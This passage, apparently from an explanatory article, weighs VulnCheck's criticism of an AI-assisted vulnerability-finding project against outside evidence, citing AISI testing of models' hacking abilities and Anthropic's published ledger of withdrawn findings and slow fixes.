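The catalogue omits flaws that partners fix privately, so the figure of 442 understates the project's results. The number of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of a programme meant to find flaws before attackers do. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis by advertising its own products.

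There is good outside evidence that the danger was real. AISI had been testing models' hacking abilities since 2023, and described the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it had seen. This doesn't rule out a marketing motive, because a company can benefit from publicity about a real danger. But Anthropic also published a ledger of its withdrawn findings, duplicates and slow progress on fixes, and VulnCheck drew much of the evidence for its criticism from it. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to publish it.
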